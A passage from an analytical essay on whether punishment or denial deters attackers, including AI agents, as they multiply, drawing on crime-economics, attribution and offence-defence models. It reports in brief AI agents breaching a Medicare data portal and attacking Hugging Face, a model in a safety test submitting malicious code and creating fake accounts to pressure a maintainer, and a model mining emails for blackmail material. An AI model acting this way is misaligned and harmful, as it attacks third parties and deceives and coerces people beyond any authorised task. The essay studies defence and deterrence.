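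Even detection can be slow in such cases. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Once investigators know which agent was responsible, they can easily reach it if it runs on its developer's computers, but it has no money, liberty or career to lose. Switching it off would disrupt its activity, but the threat of doing so would deter it only if it preferred to keep running and expected an attack to get it shut down. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but that changes the model's later behaviour whether or not the model fears anything.

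In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that sanctions, legal liability and even force may lose their effect on a rogue AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. The agents of 2026 were nowhere near that independent, but the argument about incentives already applies to them. Generous and colleagues also warn that AI could help human attackers hide their origins or spread false evidence about who was responsible, which would weaken punishment even when the culprit fears it.

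Conscience isn't a dependable substitute for the threat of punishment. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less.

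Denial is more likely than punishment to deter agents. An agent that chooses among plans by estimating which will work has a reason to drop one that looks hopeless, whether or not it cares about penalties. But trying again takes almost no effort, so defenders will probably block far more attacks by agents than they deter.

Punishment can still deter the company behind the agent. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI has offices, assets and a reputation, so it meets the conditions that its agents don't. If the threat of such lawsuits persuades developers to isolate their agents properly, it will also strengthen deterrence by denial.

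That arrangement depends on the developer controlling the agent, and a developer has no control over a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. The authorities can still punish the person running it, but first they have to find out who that is.

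## How punishment scales as attackers multiply

One threat of punishment can cover any number of people. If nobody in a country burgles because everyone believes that burglars go to prison, the courts have no burglars to try, whether the country has one million people or a hundred million. The cost of carrying out the threat depends on how many people commit the offence, not on how many might.

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Department of Justice, concludes that stricter enforcement can reduce the total amount of punishment. For example, a commuter might save $10 a day by parking illegally and risk a $30 ticket. If the chance of a ticket is 10%, he parks illegally every day and pays an average of $3 a day in fines. At 30%, he still parks illegally and pays an average of $9. At 34%, the expected fine would be $10.20, so he parks legally and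 pays nothing in fines. His average fines are therefore highest when enforcement is just short of what would deter him. Among people who gain different amounts from offending, the change is more gradual, but total punishment still rises and then falls as enforcement gets stricter.

This is the strongest argument for using punishment against many potential attackers. It depends on their continuing to believe the threat, which gets harder to ensure as their numbers grow.

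### Enforcement swamping

Police forces can't train detectives quickly, and courts and prisons take even longer to expand. When offences exceed a fixed capacity to punish them, each offender's risk of punishment falls, which makes offending more attractive and leads to more offences. Kleiman calls this enforcement swamping. He compares offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers, and thinks the same logic explains riots.

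As an invented example, suppose the authorities can punish 100 people a month, and offending stops being worthwhile once the risk of punishment reaches 0.2. (That is the break-even point in the attacker's inequality if the penalty, *F*, is 200 instead of 400.) Everyone gains the same amount from offending, can offend once a month, and knows the risk. The authorities can identify and reach every offender, and they choose whom to punish at random. The risk is therefore 100 divided by the number of offences that month, or 1 if there are 100 or fewer.

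With 400 potential offenders, each faces a 0.25 risk of punishment even if all of them offend, and that is high enough to make offending not worthwhile. As people stop offending, the risk to the others rises, so everyone ends up obeying the law. The same is true of any population up to 500.

With 1,000 potential offenders, the same budget and the same people can produce two stable outcomes. A lone offender is certain to be punished, so nobody wants to go first. But if all 1,000 offend, each faces only a 0.1 risk of punishment, so nobody has a reason to stop. A riot or a rumour that pushes the number of offences above 500 could move the population from the first outcome to the second.

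If everyone responds to the risk, the law-abiding outcome remains possible at any size. A million people could obey a law backed by only 100 punishments a month. But suppose 1% of people offend whatever the risk. In a population of 40,000, these 400 people face a risk of 0.25, and everyone else still has a reason to obey. If another 100 people offend for any reason, however, the risk to anyone who joins them falls below 0.2, and the other 39,500 have a reason to follow. In a population of 50,000, the 1% who always offend are 500 people, so the next offender's risk is already below 0.2 and the law-abiding outcome is no longer possible.

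| Potential offenders | Undeterrable 1% | Risk if only they offend | Risk if everyone offends | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | Nearly everyone obeys |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Either |
| 40,000 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | Either |
| 60,000 | 600 | 0.17 | 0.0017 | Everyone offends |

The authorities need capacity for about 2 punishments a month per 1,000 people to keep the good outcome possible, and 200 to rule out the bad outcome. A government that lets a crime wave start may therefore need a hundred times as much capacity to end it by force as it needed to prevent it.

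*Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game* (Baker and Miceli, 2024) compares several ways economists predict which of two possible outcomes people will settle on. One approach assumes that people choose the outcome they all prefer. Offenders do better when everyone offends, so this approach predicts a crime wave as soon as one is possible, at just over 500 people in the example. A more cautious approach, called global games, in effect models someone who has no idea how many others will offend and treats every number as equally likely. In the example, that person expects a risk below 0.2 once the population passes about 2,000. On either approach, the authorities would lose control long before the population reaches 50,000.

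Most of the example's assumptions affect only the numbers, but swamping depends on the assumption that capacity is fixed. A speed camera can send out a thousand fines almost as easily as ten, so each driver is as likely to be fined when a thousand are speeding as when ten are. If software could do most of a detective's work, capacity might grow along with crime in other areas too. But speed cameras rely on every car having a number plate, and anonymous attackers have no equivalent identifier.

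### How far one person's decision spreads

Standard economic models of crime, including Becker's, treat the risk of punishment as fixed when each person decides whether to offend. *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok, 1997) lets the risk fall as total crime rises. Suppose one of 1,000 potential offenders loses his job, which would lead him to commit one more crime if nobody else changed their behaviour. That crime slightly reduces the risk to the others, so they commit slightly more crimes, which reduces the risk further. In one version of the model, the man ends up committing nearly two more crimes and each of the other 999 people commits nearly one more, for a total of 1,000 extra crimes instead of one.

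That multiplier is very sensitive to how strongly people react to each other. Tabarrok assumes they react almost as strongly as they can without crime growing out of control. If they reacted half as strongly, the one extra crime would grow to only about two. The model is good evidence that forecasts ignoring this feedback will be too low when crime is rising, but it doesn't show by how much.

The feedback also works in reverse, so a temporary crackdown could have a permanent effect if it moves people from the bad outcome to the good one. Tabarrok suggests this might happen in Gary, Indiana, where the governor had sent state troopers for a limited time, but he doesn't report whether it did. His other example is the New York subway, where vandals kept repainting carriages as soon as they were clean, until the city cleaned nearly all of them in a short time. This is closer to denial than punishment,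 since cleaning a carriage takes away the vandals' audience even if nobody catches them.

When enforcement is overstretched, heavier penalties may be the wrong response. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, study two people who can each commit a severe crime, a moderate crime or none. An investigator has time to check only one of them and picks whoever looks more suspicious. Suppose every crime carries the maximum penalty of 100. If both people commit severe crimes, each has a 50% chance of being checked and an expected penalty of 50. If only one does, the investigator picks that person, say, 80% of the time, so the expected penalty is 80. Someone who gains 60 from a severe crime will therefore commit it only if the other person does.

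If the government reduces the penalty for moderate crimes during a crime wave, both people can go from severe crime to no crime. A person who switches to a moderate crime looks less suspicious than the other and risks a smaller penalty, so switching may be worthwhile. Once both have switched, neither looks less suspicious than the other, and moderate crime may no longer be worth the risk. When crime is already low, the same reduction may tempt people into moderate crimes, so Becker's case for maximum penalties is weakest during a crime wave.

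Bond and Hagerty also find that adding investigators can increase severe crime. It raises the risk of being caught for a moderate crime by a larger proportion than for a severe one, so some moderate offenders switch to severe crimes. Spending the money on better information about whom to investigate is often safer.

### Concentrating on a few people at a time

A government may be able to curb a crime wave without more capacity to punish. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer described how in a 2009 paper, *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, and Kleiman's article *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* explains the method with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round.

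If both break the rule, each has an even chance of paying $15, an expected loss of $7.50. That is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both keep breaking the rule. Now suppose the authorities announce that whenever both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al is certain to lose $15 if he breaks it, so he obeys. Bob is then the only person left to punish, so he obeys too. The authorities stop both violations without adding capacity or punishing anyone. In theory they could extend this order of punishment to any number of people after Bob.

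With more offenders, the authorities can work in stages, which Kleiman calls dynamic concentration. In the earlier example with 1,000 offenders, they could announce that for now they will punish only people in one group of 400. Anyone in that group faces a risk of punishment of at least 0.25, so nearly all of them stop. The authorities then have most of their capacity free and can extend the threat to another 400 people while maintaining it for the first group.

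The undeterrable 1% slow this down because they keep using up capacity in every group. If the authorities extend the threat as fast as they can while keeping the risk at 0.2, they need 23 rounds to cover 10,000 people and about 160 to cover 40,000, and they can never cover more than 50,000. In a population of 60,000, about 10,000 people would therefore be free to offend. Concentration would still be well worth doing, since it could keep most people law-abiding when equal treatment would deter nobody.

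*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) reaches a similar result for tax audits. Suppose a false claim saves a taxpayer $100 and the fine is $1,000. If the tax office audits 6% of all taxpayers, the expected fine is $60, so everyone cheats. If it instead audits 12% of only the half whose names begin with A to M, their expected fine is $120 and they stop cheating. The other half were cheating anyway, so ignoring them doesn't increase cheating. The tax office could deter slightly more people by auditing 10% of a group containing three-fifths of taxpayers.

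Lando and Shavell point out that people must know they are in the targeted group and must be unable to leave it easily. Taxpayers usually meet both conditions, because they know their own names and can't easily change them. Lando and Shavell add that if a government can increase enforcement everywhere at a constant cost per unit, it has no reason to concentrate it on one group.

Concentrating on named people doesn't work against anonymous attackers. The authorities can't tell Al that he is first on the list if they have never heard of him, and after an attack they may not know whether Al or Bob did it. In a later article, Kleiman recommends communicating threats directly to the people whose behaviour the authorities want to change. He applies this to groups such as gang members and drug users on probation, whom the authorities can find and speak to.

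The authorities can concentrate on types of attack instead. Lemos and Stein (2010) recommend going after the worst violations first. People who know that only the worst offenders face punishment will try not to be among them. As they scale back, the next-worst violations become the worst, and those offenders have to scale back too. A government could similarly promise to investigate every cyberattack on a hospital before any others. It wouldn't need a list of hackers, because hackers know whether they are attacking a hospital.

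Concentrating enforcement on one group of attackers can raise their risk of being caught only as far as the evidence allows. If good detectives can solve one hospital attack in ten, the risk stays at 0.1 even when they work on nothing else, which deters nobody in the earlier example. Hackers can also leave the targeted group by choosing another victim.

### One attack and many suspects

Attackers swamp a defender when there are too many of them to punish. If they are also anonymous, the defender may lack the evidence to tell whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this second problem with several attackers who can hide behind one another. The paper is mainly about states and cyberattacks.

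The model has one defender and *n* potential attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a clue, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

A defender can misread the evidence of an attack in several ways. When the Stuxnet worm was wrecking Iran's nuclear centrifuges, Iran at first blamed faulty parts and incompetence and failed to detect the attack. In 1998 the US Defense Department initially blamed Iraq for intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attack on its voter database, but the hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which wanted to simulate an attack.

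The defender uses the clue to work out how likely it is that each attacker is guilty. Let *g* be the chance that somebody gets an opportunity, and *aᵢ* the chance that attacker *i* takes it. Let *eᵢ* be the chance that an attack by *i* produces this particular clue, and *e₀* the chance that the clue appears when there was no attack. Then

*suspicion of i = g·aᵢ·eᵢ / [g(a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ) + (n − g(a₁ + … + aₙ))e₀]*

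The numerator is how often *i* attacks and leaves this clue, and the denominator is how often the clue appears for any reason, including false alarms. Without false alarms, *e₀* is zero and the formula simplifies to *aᵢeᵢ / (a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ)*. If the attackers are also identical and the clue is equally likely to come from any of them, every term in the sum is the same, and the suspicion of each attacker is 1/*n*.

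The defender gains something by retaliating against the guilty party but loses something by hitting an innocent one. If the gain is a quarter of the loss, the defender retaliates only when more than 80% sure. When the suspects are identical and the only clue is useless, the defender is 50% sure of each if there are two suspects and 0.1% sure of each if there are a thousand.

Better clues help, but the more suspects there are, the stronger a clue must be. To make the defender 75% sure when there are two suspects, a clue must be three times as likely to come from the guilty attacker as from the other one. With ten suspects, it must be 27 times as likely to come from the guilty attacker as from any other, and with a thousand, 2,997 times. Some evidence is that strong, such as a bank account in the thief's own name. But a clue that could show which of two rival states attacked may be nearly useless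 for identifying one of a thousand hackers who use the same tools.

The earlier example assumed a fixed capacity of 100 punishments a month, however many potential offenders there were. But if each case takes more work because there are more suspects to rule out, the same number of detectives will solve fewer cases as attackers multiply, and swamping will start sooner.

### How one attacker shelters the others

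Suppose three attackers are equally aggressive and the clue doesn't distinguish between them, so each gets a third of the suspicion. If the first starts attacking four times as often as each of the others, its share rises to two thirds and theirs fall to a sixth each. The other two now have less fear of retaliation, so they attack more. That takes some suspicion off the first attacker, which then attacks more than it would have if the others hadn't changed their behavior. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that if Americans come to assume Russia is behind every hack, China or even France can hack them and let Russia take the blame.

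Some attackers try to get others blamed for their attacks. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one stable outcome, even though this feedback resembles a crime wave. This is because suspicion depends on how often each attacker attacks compared with the others. If all of them attack twice as often, each one's share of the suspicion stays the same, or rises slightly because false alarms now account for a smaller fraction of the clues. Attacking together therefore gives them no extra protection.

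There can't be two outcomes. If there were, the attacker whose attack rate rose by the largest proportion from the first to the second would be more suspect in the second and would face more retaliation after an attack. It would therefore want to attack less, which contradicts the assumption that it attacks more.

In crime-wave models, the risk of punishment falls as the total number of offences rises, because the authorities can punish only so many. The defender in Baliga and colleagues' model has no such limit. That assumption is reasonable for a large state facing a few rivals, but a police force facing thousands of hackers is short of both evidence and capacity, so the proof does not rule out a crime wave in its case.

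### When better attribution backfires

Baliga and colleagues find that only some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence in their model. The defender can reduce false alarms, or detect more attacks whose culprit is obvious. Detecting more attacks of every kind also helps, as long as the newly detected ones are as easy to attribute as the rest. If a certain kind of attack never leads to retaliation against the real culprit, the defender is better off not noticing it at all, because noticing it only confuses the evidence about other attackers.

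Other improvements can make things worse. In one hypothetical case, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Each attack it detects leaves a clue that looks either Israeli or Saudi. An Israeli-looking clue is 76% likely to mean Israel attacked, and a Saudi-looking clue always means Saudi Arabia did, so Iran retaliates in both cases. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half.

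Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but they look Saudi. A Saudi-looking clue is no longer strong enough evidence of Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, the Israeli-looking clue becomes less reliable too, and Iran stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

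A defender can also weaken deterrence by finding evidence that makes only some attributions certain. Suppose the United States sometimes retaliates after apparent attacks from North Korean servers, some of which are false alarms. Its analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that they can detect in a quarter of its attacks. The United States now always retaliates when they find the code, but it retaliates less often than before when they don't, because the alarm is then more likely to be false. In the paper's example, the overall chance of retaliation after a North Korean attack falls from 50% to about 42%, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

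These results qualify Bond and Hagerty's advice to spend money on better information. But the numbers are hypothetical, and both cases depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. The model also leaves out denial. A system that detects more intrusions may let a company stop them before they do damage, which could easily be worth more than whatever deterrence it loses.

A defender can avoid some of the damage by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. In the North Korean case, the United States could promise to keep retaliating after the weaker clue. Baliga and colleagues find that every attacker attacks less when the defender can make the best possible commitment, though that commitment may involve retaliating less after the most ambiguous clues. They also advise directing extra retaliation at the attackers that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive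 ones. A government may be able to follow such a policy towards a few rival states, but a criminal court has much less freedom to do so because it can't promise to convict people on evidence it considers weak.

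## How denial scales as attackers multiply

Denial, like punishment, can run out of capacity as attackers multiply if each additional attacker adds to the defender's work. A lock costs the same however many burglars try it, but a checkpoint where guards question every visitor needs more guards as the number of visitors grows.

### What drives the cost of a defence

A shared defence covers many targets for a one-time cost. When a software company repairs a flaw, for example, writing the repair costs the same for a million customers as for a thousand, and the repair doesn't wear out however many hackers test it. Locks cost money for each target, so the total grows with the number of houses but not burglars. Interceptor missiles cost money for each attack, because an interceptor can destroy only one incoming missile.

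If targets increase tenfold and attacks a hundredfold, the cost of locks rises tenfold and the cost of interceptors rises at least a hundredfold. The cost of writing the repair, which all the targets share, doesn't change.

The bill for interceptors can rise even faster than the number of attacks because interceptors sometimes miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use a standard formula for a ship that fires all its interceptors at once. With *A* incoming missiles and *D* interceptors spread evenly among them, the expected number of hits on the ship is

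*QA(1 − P)^(D/A)*

where *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile and *Q* is the chance that a missile that gets past hits the ship. Suppose *P* is 0.8, *Q* is 1 and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, so 4% get through. The ship can expect 0.4 hits from 10 missiles but 4 hits from 100, even though it now fires ten times as many interceptors. To get back to 0.4 or below, it needs four interceptors per missile. Ten times as many missiles have then raised the number of interceptors from 20 to 400.

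Security alerts use up analysts' time, much as attacks use up interceptors. In *The Adversarial Discount*, a 2026 model of the AI arms race in cybersecurity, attackers aim their AI at whatever the defender does best. If the defender is good at sorting alerts, the model predicts that attackers will flood it with alerts. Automation reduces the work of checking each alert, but the total work still grows with the number of alerts.

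In the same model, a defender that shares warning signs among all its systems is no worse off as the number of systems grows, because an attack on one helps protect the rest. This holds only if the sharing is complete, and competing companies may refuse to share that much.

Somebody has to pay for a shared repair, and each customer still has to install it. A repair that costs $100,000 and saves each of 10,000 firms $100 is worth $1 million altogether, but no single firm would buy it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a related result for firms that can infect one another. Each firm protects itself only against the infections that come back to it, so the firms that could infect the most others fall furthest short of the protection that would be best for everyone.

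A shared system is also a more valuable target. Suppose a break-in yields 10 for each firm it reaches, and breaking into a supplier that serves many firms costs 990 more than breaking into one firm. Attackers will prefer the supplier once it serves more than 100 firms. Nagaraj and Lee derive such a threshold and point out that better protection for the supplier and a higher risk of punishment for attacking it both raise the threshold.

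Some defences also last longer than others. A bank can permanently remove an AI agent's power to send money, or it can leave the agent that power and monitor its payments. The monitoring has to keep up with attackers as they improve. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, which uses made-up numbers and discounts future costs at 10% per period, monitoring costs 5 in total if attackers' abilities stay the same and 50 if they grow by 9% per period. Removing the power costs 2 in both cases, but the bank also gives up the use of an agent that can send money, which might be worth far more than 2.

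### Repeated attempts

If each of *N* independent attempts succeeds with chance *p*, the chance that they all fail is *(1 − p)^N*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

A defence that stops 99% of attempts leaves a 1% risk from one attempt. Over 100 attempts, the risk of at least one success is 63%, and over 10,000 a success is practically certain. To hold that risk to 5%, the defender must reduce *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to about 0.0005 against 100 attempts and about 0.000005 against 10,000.

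Nobody can build a single defence that good, but the failure rates of independent layers multiply. If each layer stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, four layers let through one attempt in 10,000. Against 100 attempts, that keeps the risk of a breach to about 1%, where three layers would leave it at nearly 10%. Six layers achieve the same 1% against 10,000 attempts, and eight against a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts requires one more layer, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

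For a defender who mainly wants to avoid any successful attack, deterring nine attackers in ten is as useful as adding one more layer of defense, because both cut the expected number of successes to a tenth. Deterring half of them is as useful as about a third of a layer.

Attempts also add up over time. A defence that faces 100 attempts a year will face 10,000 in a century, and a risk of 1% a year becomes 63% over the same period.

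The 5% limit makes sense only if a single success would be intolerable. Most harms are less serious, and for those the defender should consider the average loss, which is *N* times *p* times the harm from each success. At a fixed *p*, this loss grows in proportion to *N*. A shop that stops 99% of thefts and loses $200 to each of the rest can expect to lose $200 from 100 attempts and $20,000 from 10,000. Another layer of defense that stops 90% of the remaining thefts would save $180 in the first case and $18,000 in the second. If the layer costs $5,000, the shop should buy it only in the second case, and then accept the thefts that still succeed.

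A government trying to prevent the release of a pathogen that could kill millions can't reason this way, because the first successful attack does nearly all the harm. It has to keep adding layers of defense as *N* grows or find a way to reduce *N*.

### One flaw behind every layer

Adding layers works this well only if they fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the layers rely on the same faulty component, and that if they do, each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the fault and getting past every layer. With 100 attempts and four layers, this possibility raises the risk from about 1% to about 2%. With 10,000 attempts and six layers, an attacker will almost certainly find the fault if it exists, so the risk rises from about 1% to about 11%.

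A seventh layer would bring that down only to about 10%, and more layers of the same kind would not lower it further. Halving the chance of a common fault would cut the risk to about 6%. The more attackers there are, the more a defender should spend on looking for common faults, or on replacing one layer with something that works differently, rather than on adding layers.

Defenses can also share a weakness outside their software, such as a common password. Dividing a network into sealed segments is meant to contain an infection, but Nagaraj and Lee consider the division close to useless if the same stolen password opens every segment and the attacker can enter several at once. They therefore want each segment to have separate passwords and suppliers. They also warn that AI monitors built on one underlying model share its blind spots, so a bank with a dozen of them may be no better protected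 than a bank with one.

This is awkward for shared defences, which are cheap because they are the same everywhere. A flaw in one is also the same everywhere.

### When both sides spend more

The calculations so far show what a defender must do to keep up as the number of attackers grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead ask how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. The balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. They argue that it usually changes with the amount spent, though people often treat it as a fixed ratio for each technology. For example, an invader can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall twice as long is much more than twice as useful.

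Their main example for computers concerns software flaws that the defender hasn't discovered. Suppose a system has *V* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs *D*. On average, the attacker ends up with

*A(V − D)/V*

flaws that still work. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each side finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Equal growth in spending helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

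Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less spending, the attacker can find gaps.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at any.

They find the same pattern in ground invasions, because only so many troops can usefully fit along a front. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid wall around a ship. Defensive drones might meet it, because they could hover near the target and destroy several attackers one after another.

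Their model has a single attacker, but it is easy to extend. If *n* attackers each find *A* flaws independently, the expected number of unrepaired flaws that at least one of them knows is

*(V − D)(1 − (1 − A/V)^n)*

Suppose the defender has repaired 50 of the 100 flaws and each attacker finds 10. One attacker has 5 usable flaws on average, ten attackers have about 33 between them, and a hundred have practically all 50. Further attackers find nothing new. If the defender had repaired 99 flaws, a million attackers would have only one flaw between them. So if a defender can find nearly every flaw, the work required depends on the number of flaws and hardly at all on the number of attackers. This is the best case for denial against many attackers, although one remaining flaw could still be enough for a disaster.

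The best case requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. This would be easier if attackers and defenders used similar tools and so tended to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation might bring about. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that companies have to spend money on defense. A small hospital that never updates its computers, for example, does not benefit from tools that could find every flaw in them.

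Defenders also have to find flaws before attackers do. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this search as a race in which the attacker sees how much the defender has invested and then decides how hard to search. If an attacker finds a given flaw at an average rate *v* and the defender at a rate *m*, the attacker finds it first with chance *v/(v + m)*. With *n* equal attackers, the chance that one of them finds it before the defender is *nv/(nv + m)*. To keep that chance at 5%, the defender must search 19 times as fast as all the attackers combined. The speed it needs therefore grows in proportion to *n*, even though a finished repair is a shared defence against all of them. The defender can avoid the race by searching the software before releasing it, when attackers don't yet have it to search.

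A finding about one kind of attack may not apply to another, even against the same defender. An essay by The Course Correct on misconceptions about the offence-defence balance describes an imaginary country that must spend three times as much as its neighbour to seize half the neighbour's land. It might need to spend only as much as the neighbour to seize all of it, if the neighbour has too few people to defend everywhere. Similarly, a company may be able to stop hackers from shutting down its whole network but not from reading one employee's email.

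### Why most people escape attack

Many people with weak passwords never get robbed, even though one gap can be enough for an attacker. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

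In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that everyone needs protection from some attacks, such as mass phishing emails, because they cost hardly more to aim at two million people than at one million. Most other attacks take some work on each victim. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who does that work must find people worth much more than average and be able to tell who they are.

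Suppose a fraction *d* of people would be profitable victims, and a fraction *T* of attacks must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker has to choose targets by some visible sign, such as job or postcode. Herley shows that when *d* is small, the sign must be at least *T/d* times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common. For comparison, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it. Criminals therefore can't pick out most profitable victims, so most of them escape.

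Criminals also have trouble getting paid. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transfers. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million.

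Industrial equipment may be another example of missing attacks. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 industrial control devices connected to the internet. Researchers had warned of attacks on such devices for nearly a decade, but they hadn't come, even as the number of vulnerable devices kept growing. That fits Herley's argument, though a lack of attacks can't by itself show why attackers stayed away.

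Herley acknowledges that his argument fails if attacks cost nothing, and cheap AI labour brings some attacks much closer to being free. Suppose a criminal spends $20 on researching and approaching each victim and earns $400 from a success. To break even, one attack in 20 must succeed, as in the example above. If an AI agent does the same work for 20 cents, only one in 2,000 must succeed. The sign then needs to be only 5 times as common among profitable victims, rather than 500 times. A test as good as a mammogram would be more than enough, and at that accuracy it would pick out 94% of the profitable victims. Most of them would then be exposed, where few were before, although their own defences are no worse.

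AI can also find better signs. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The model found, without human help, evidence of an executive's affair with another employee, which a criminal could have used for blackmail. The researchers also expected attackers to look for easy flaws in products with only thousands of users, which a skilled human would seldom have bothered to attack. Some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely in 2025, but they expected the incentive to grow as models got cheaper.

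The cost of collecting the money may fall more slowly. If the criminal has to spend $300 on money mules for each successful theft, he gains only $100. Even if labour costs just 20 cents per attack, one attack in 500 must then succeed for him to break even. The sign he uses to pick targets must be 20 times as common among profitable victims as among other people, which makes it a stronger indicator than a mammogram. So making stolen money harder to collect can protect people even when AI does the rest of the work for almost nothing. It helps less against blackmailers, whose victims send the money themselves and may not tell the bank.

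Herley also suggests creating fake targets that waste criminals' time. If criminals break even when one attack in 20 succeeds, about 20 convincing fakes for each real victim are enough to make the attacks unprofitable. If they break even at one in 2,000, the defender needs about 2,000 fakes per victim. AI makes fakes cheaper too, so this might still be affordable, but the defender has to keep adding fakes as attack costs fall.

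None of this applies to an attacker who isn't trying to make money. Someone who wants to black out a city may be happy to spend his savings on one successful attack.

### Whether denial also weakens the motive

Nagaraj and Lee argue that prevention makes attacks less likely to succeed and gives attackers less reason to build up their ability to attack. If both effects held against many small attackers, the number of attacks blocked would greatly understate the value of denial.

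In their model, one attacker chooses how much ability, *u*, to build. Let *x* be the fraction of the danger that prevention leaves in place and *G* the value to the attacker of each unit of ability when there is no prevention. The attacker maximises

*Gux − cu²/2*

where the second term is the cost of building the ability. The best choice is *u = Gx/c*, so halving *x* makes the attacker build half as much. The harm depends on *u* times *x*, so it falls to a quarter. Half of the effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from blocking attacks and half from weakening the motive.

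The exact split depends on the cost rising with the square of *u*. If it rose with the cube, halving *x* would cut the harm to about 35% of its original level. If the attacker's ability were fixed, the harm would only halve.

In a crowd of small attackers, each mostly decides whether to attack rather than how much ability to build. Each attacks if the chance of success, *s*, is above its own break-even point. If these break-even points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, halving *s* halves both the number of attackers and their success rate, so successful attacks fall to a quarter. That matches Nagaraj and Lee's result, though for a different reason.

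But diffuse attackers with cheap tools don't have evenly spread break-even points. In the earlier example of an attacker with all four diffuse features, the break-even point was 0.02. If every attacker is like that, cutting *s* from 0.5 to 0.25 only halves successful attacks, because it discourages nobody. Attackers are discouraged only when *s* falls below 0.02, as it does when cut from 0.03 to 0.015, and then all of them are discouraged at once. Few defenders reach that level of protection.

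Attackers may also get their abilities without paying to develop them, for example by downloading a free hacking tool. Hackers can also use AI that writes software, which companies develop because millions of customers want it. A bank's defences, however good, do nothing to reduce that investment.

Nagaraj and Lee also acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative and that they leave out punishment as a repeated threat and attackers who work together. A gang that shares the cost of a large attack might go ahead where a lone attacker would not. Their result is most plausible for a state or a well-funded gang that has to build an expensive, specialised ability to attack a target whose defences it can see. Against diffuse attackers, a defender should plan on the direct effect of its defences and not count on them to reduce attackers' motivation.

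### The costs compared

The table below compares denial and punishment as the number of potential attackers rises from 100 to 10,000. For denial, each attacker makes one attempt, each layer or interceptor independently stops 90% of the attempts it meets, and the defender wants at most a 5% risk that at least one attempt succeeds. For punishment, the numbers come from the enforcement swamping example, in which 1% of people offend whatever the risk and the rest stop once the risk of punishment reaches 0.2.

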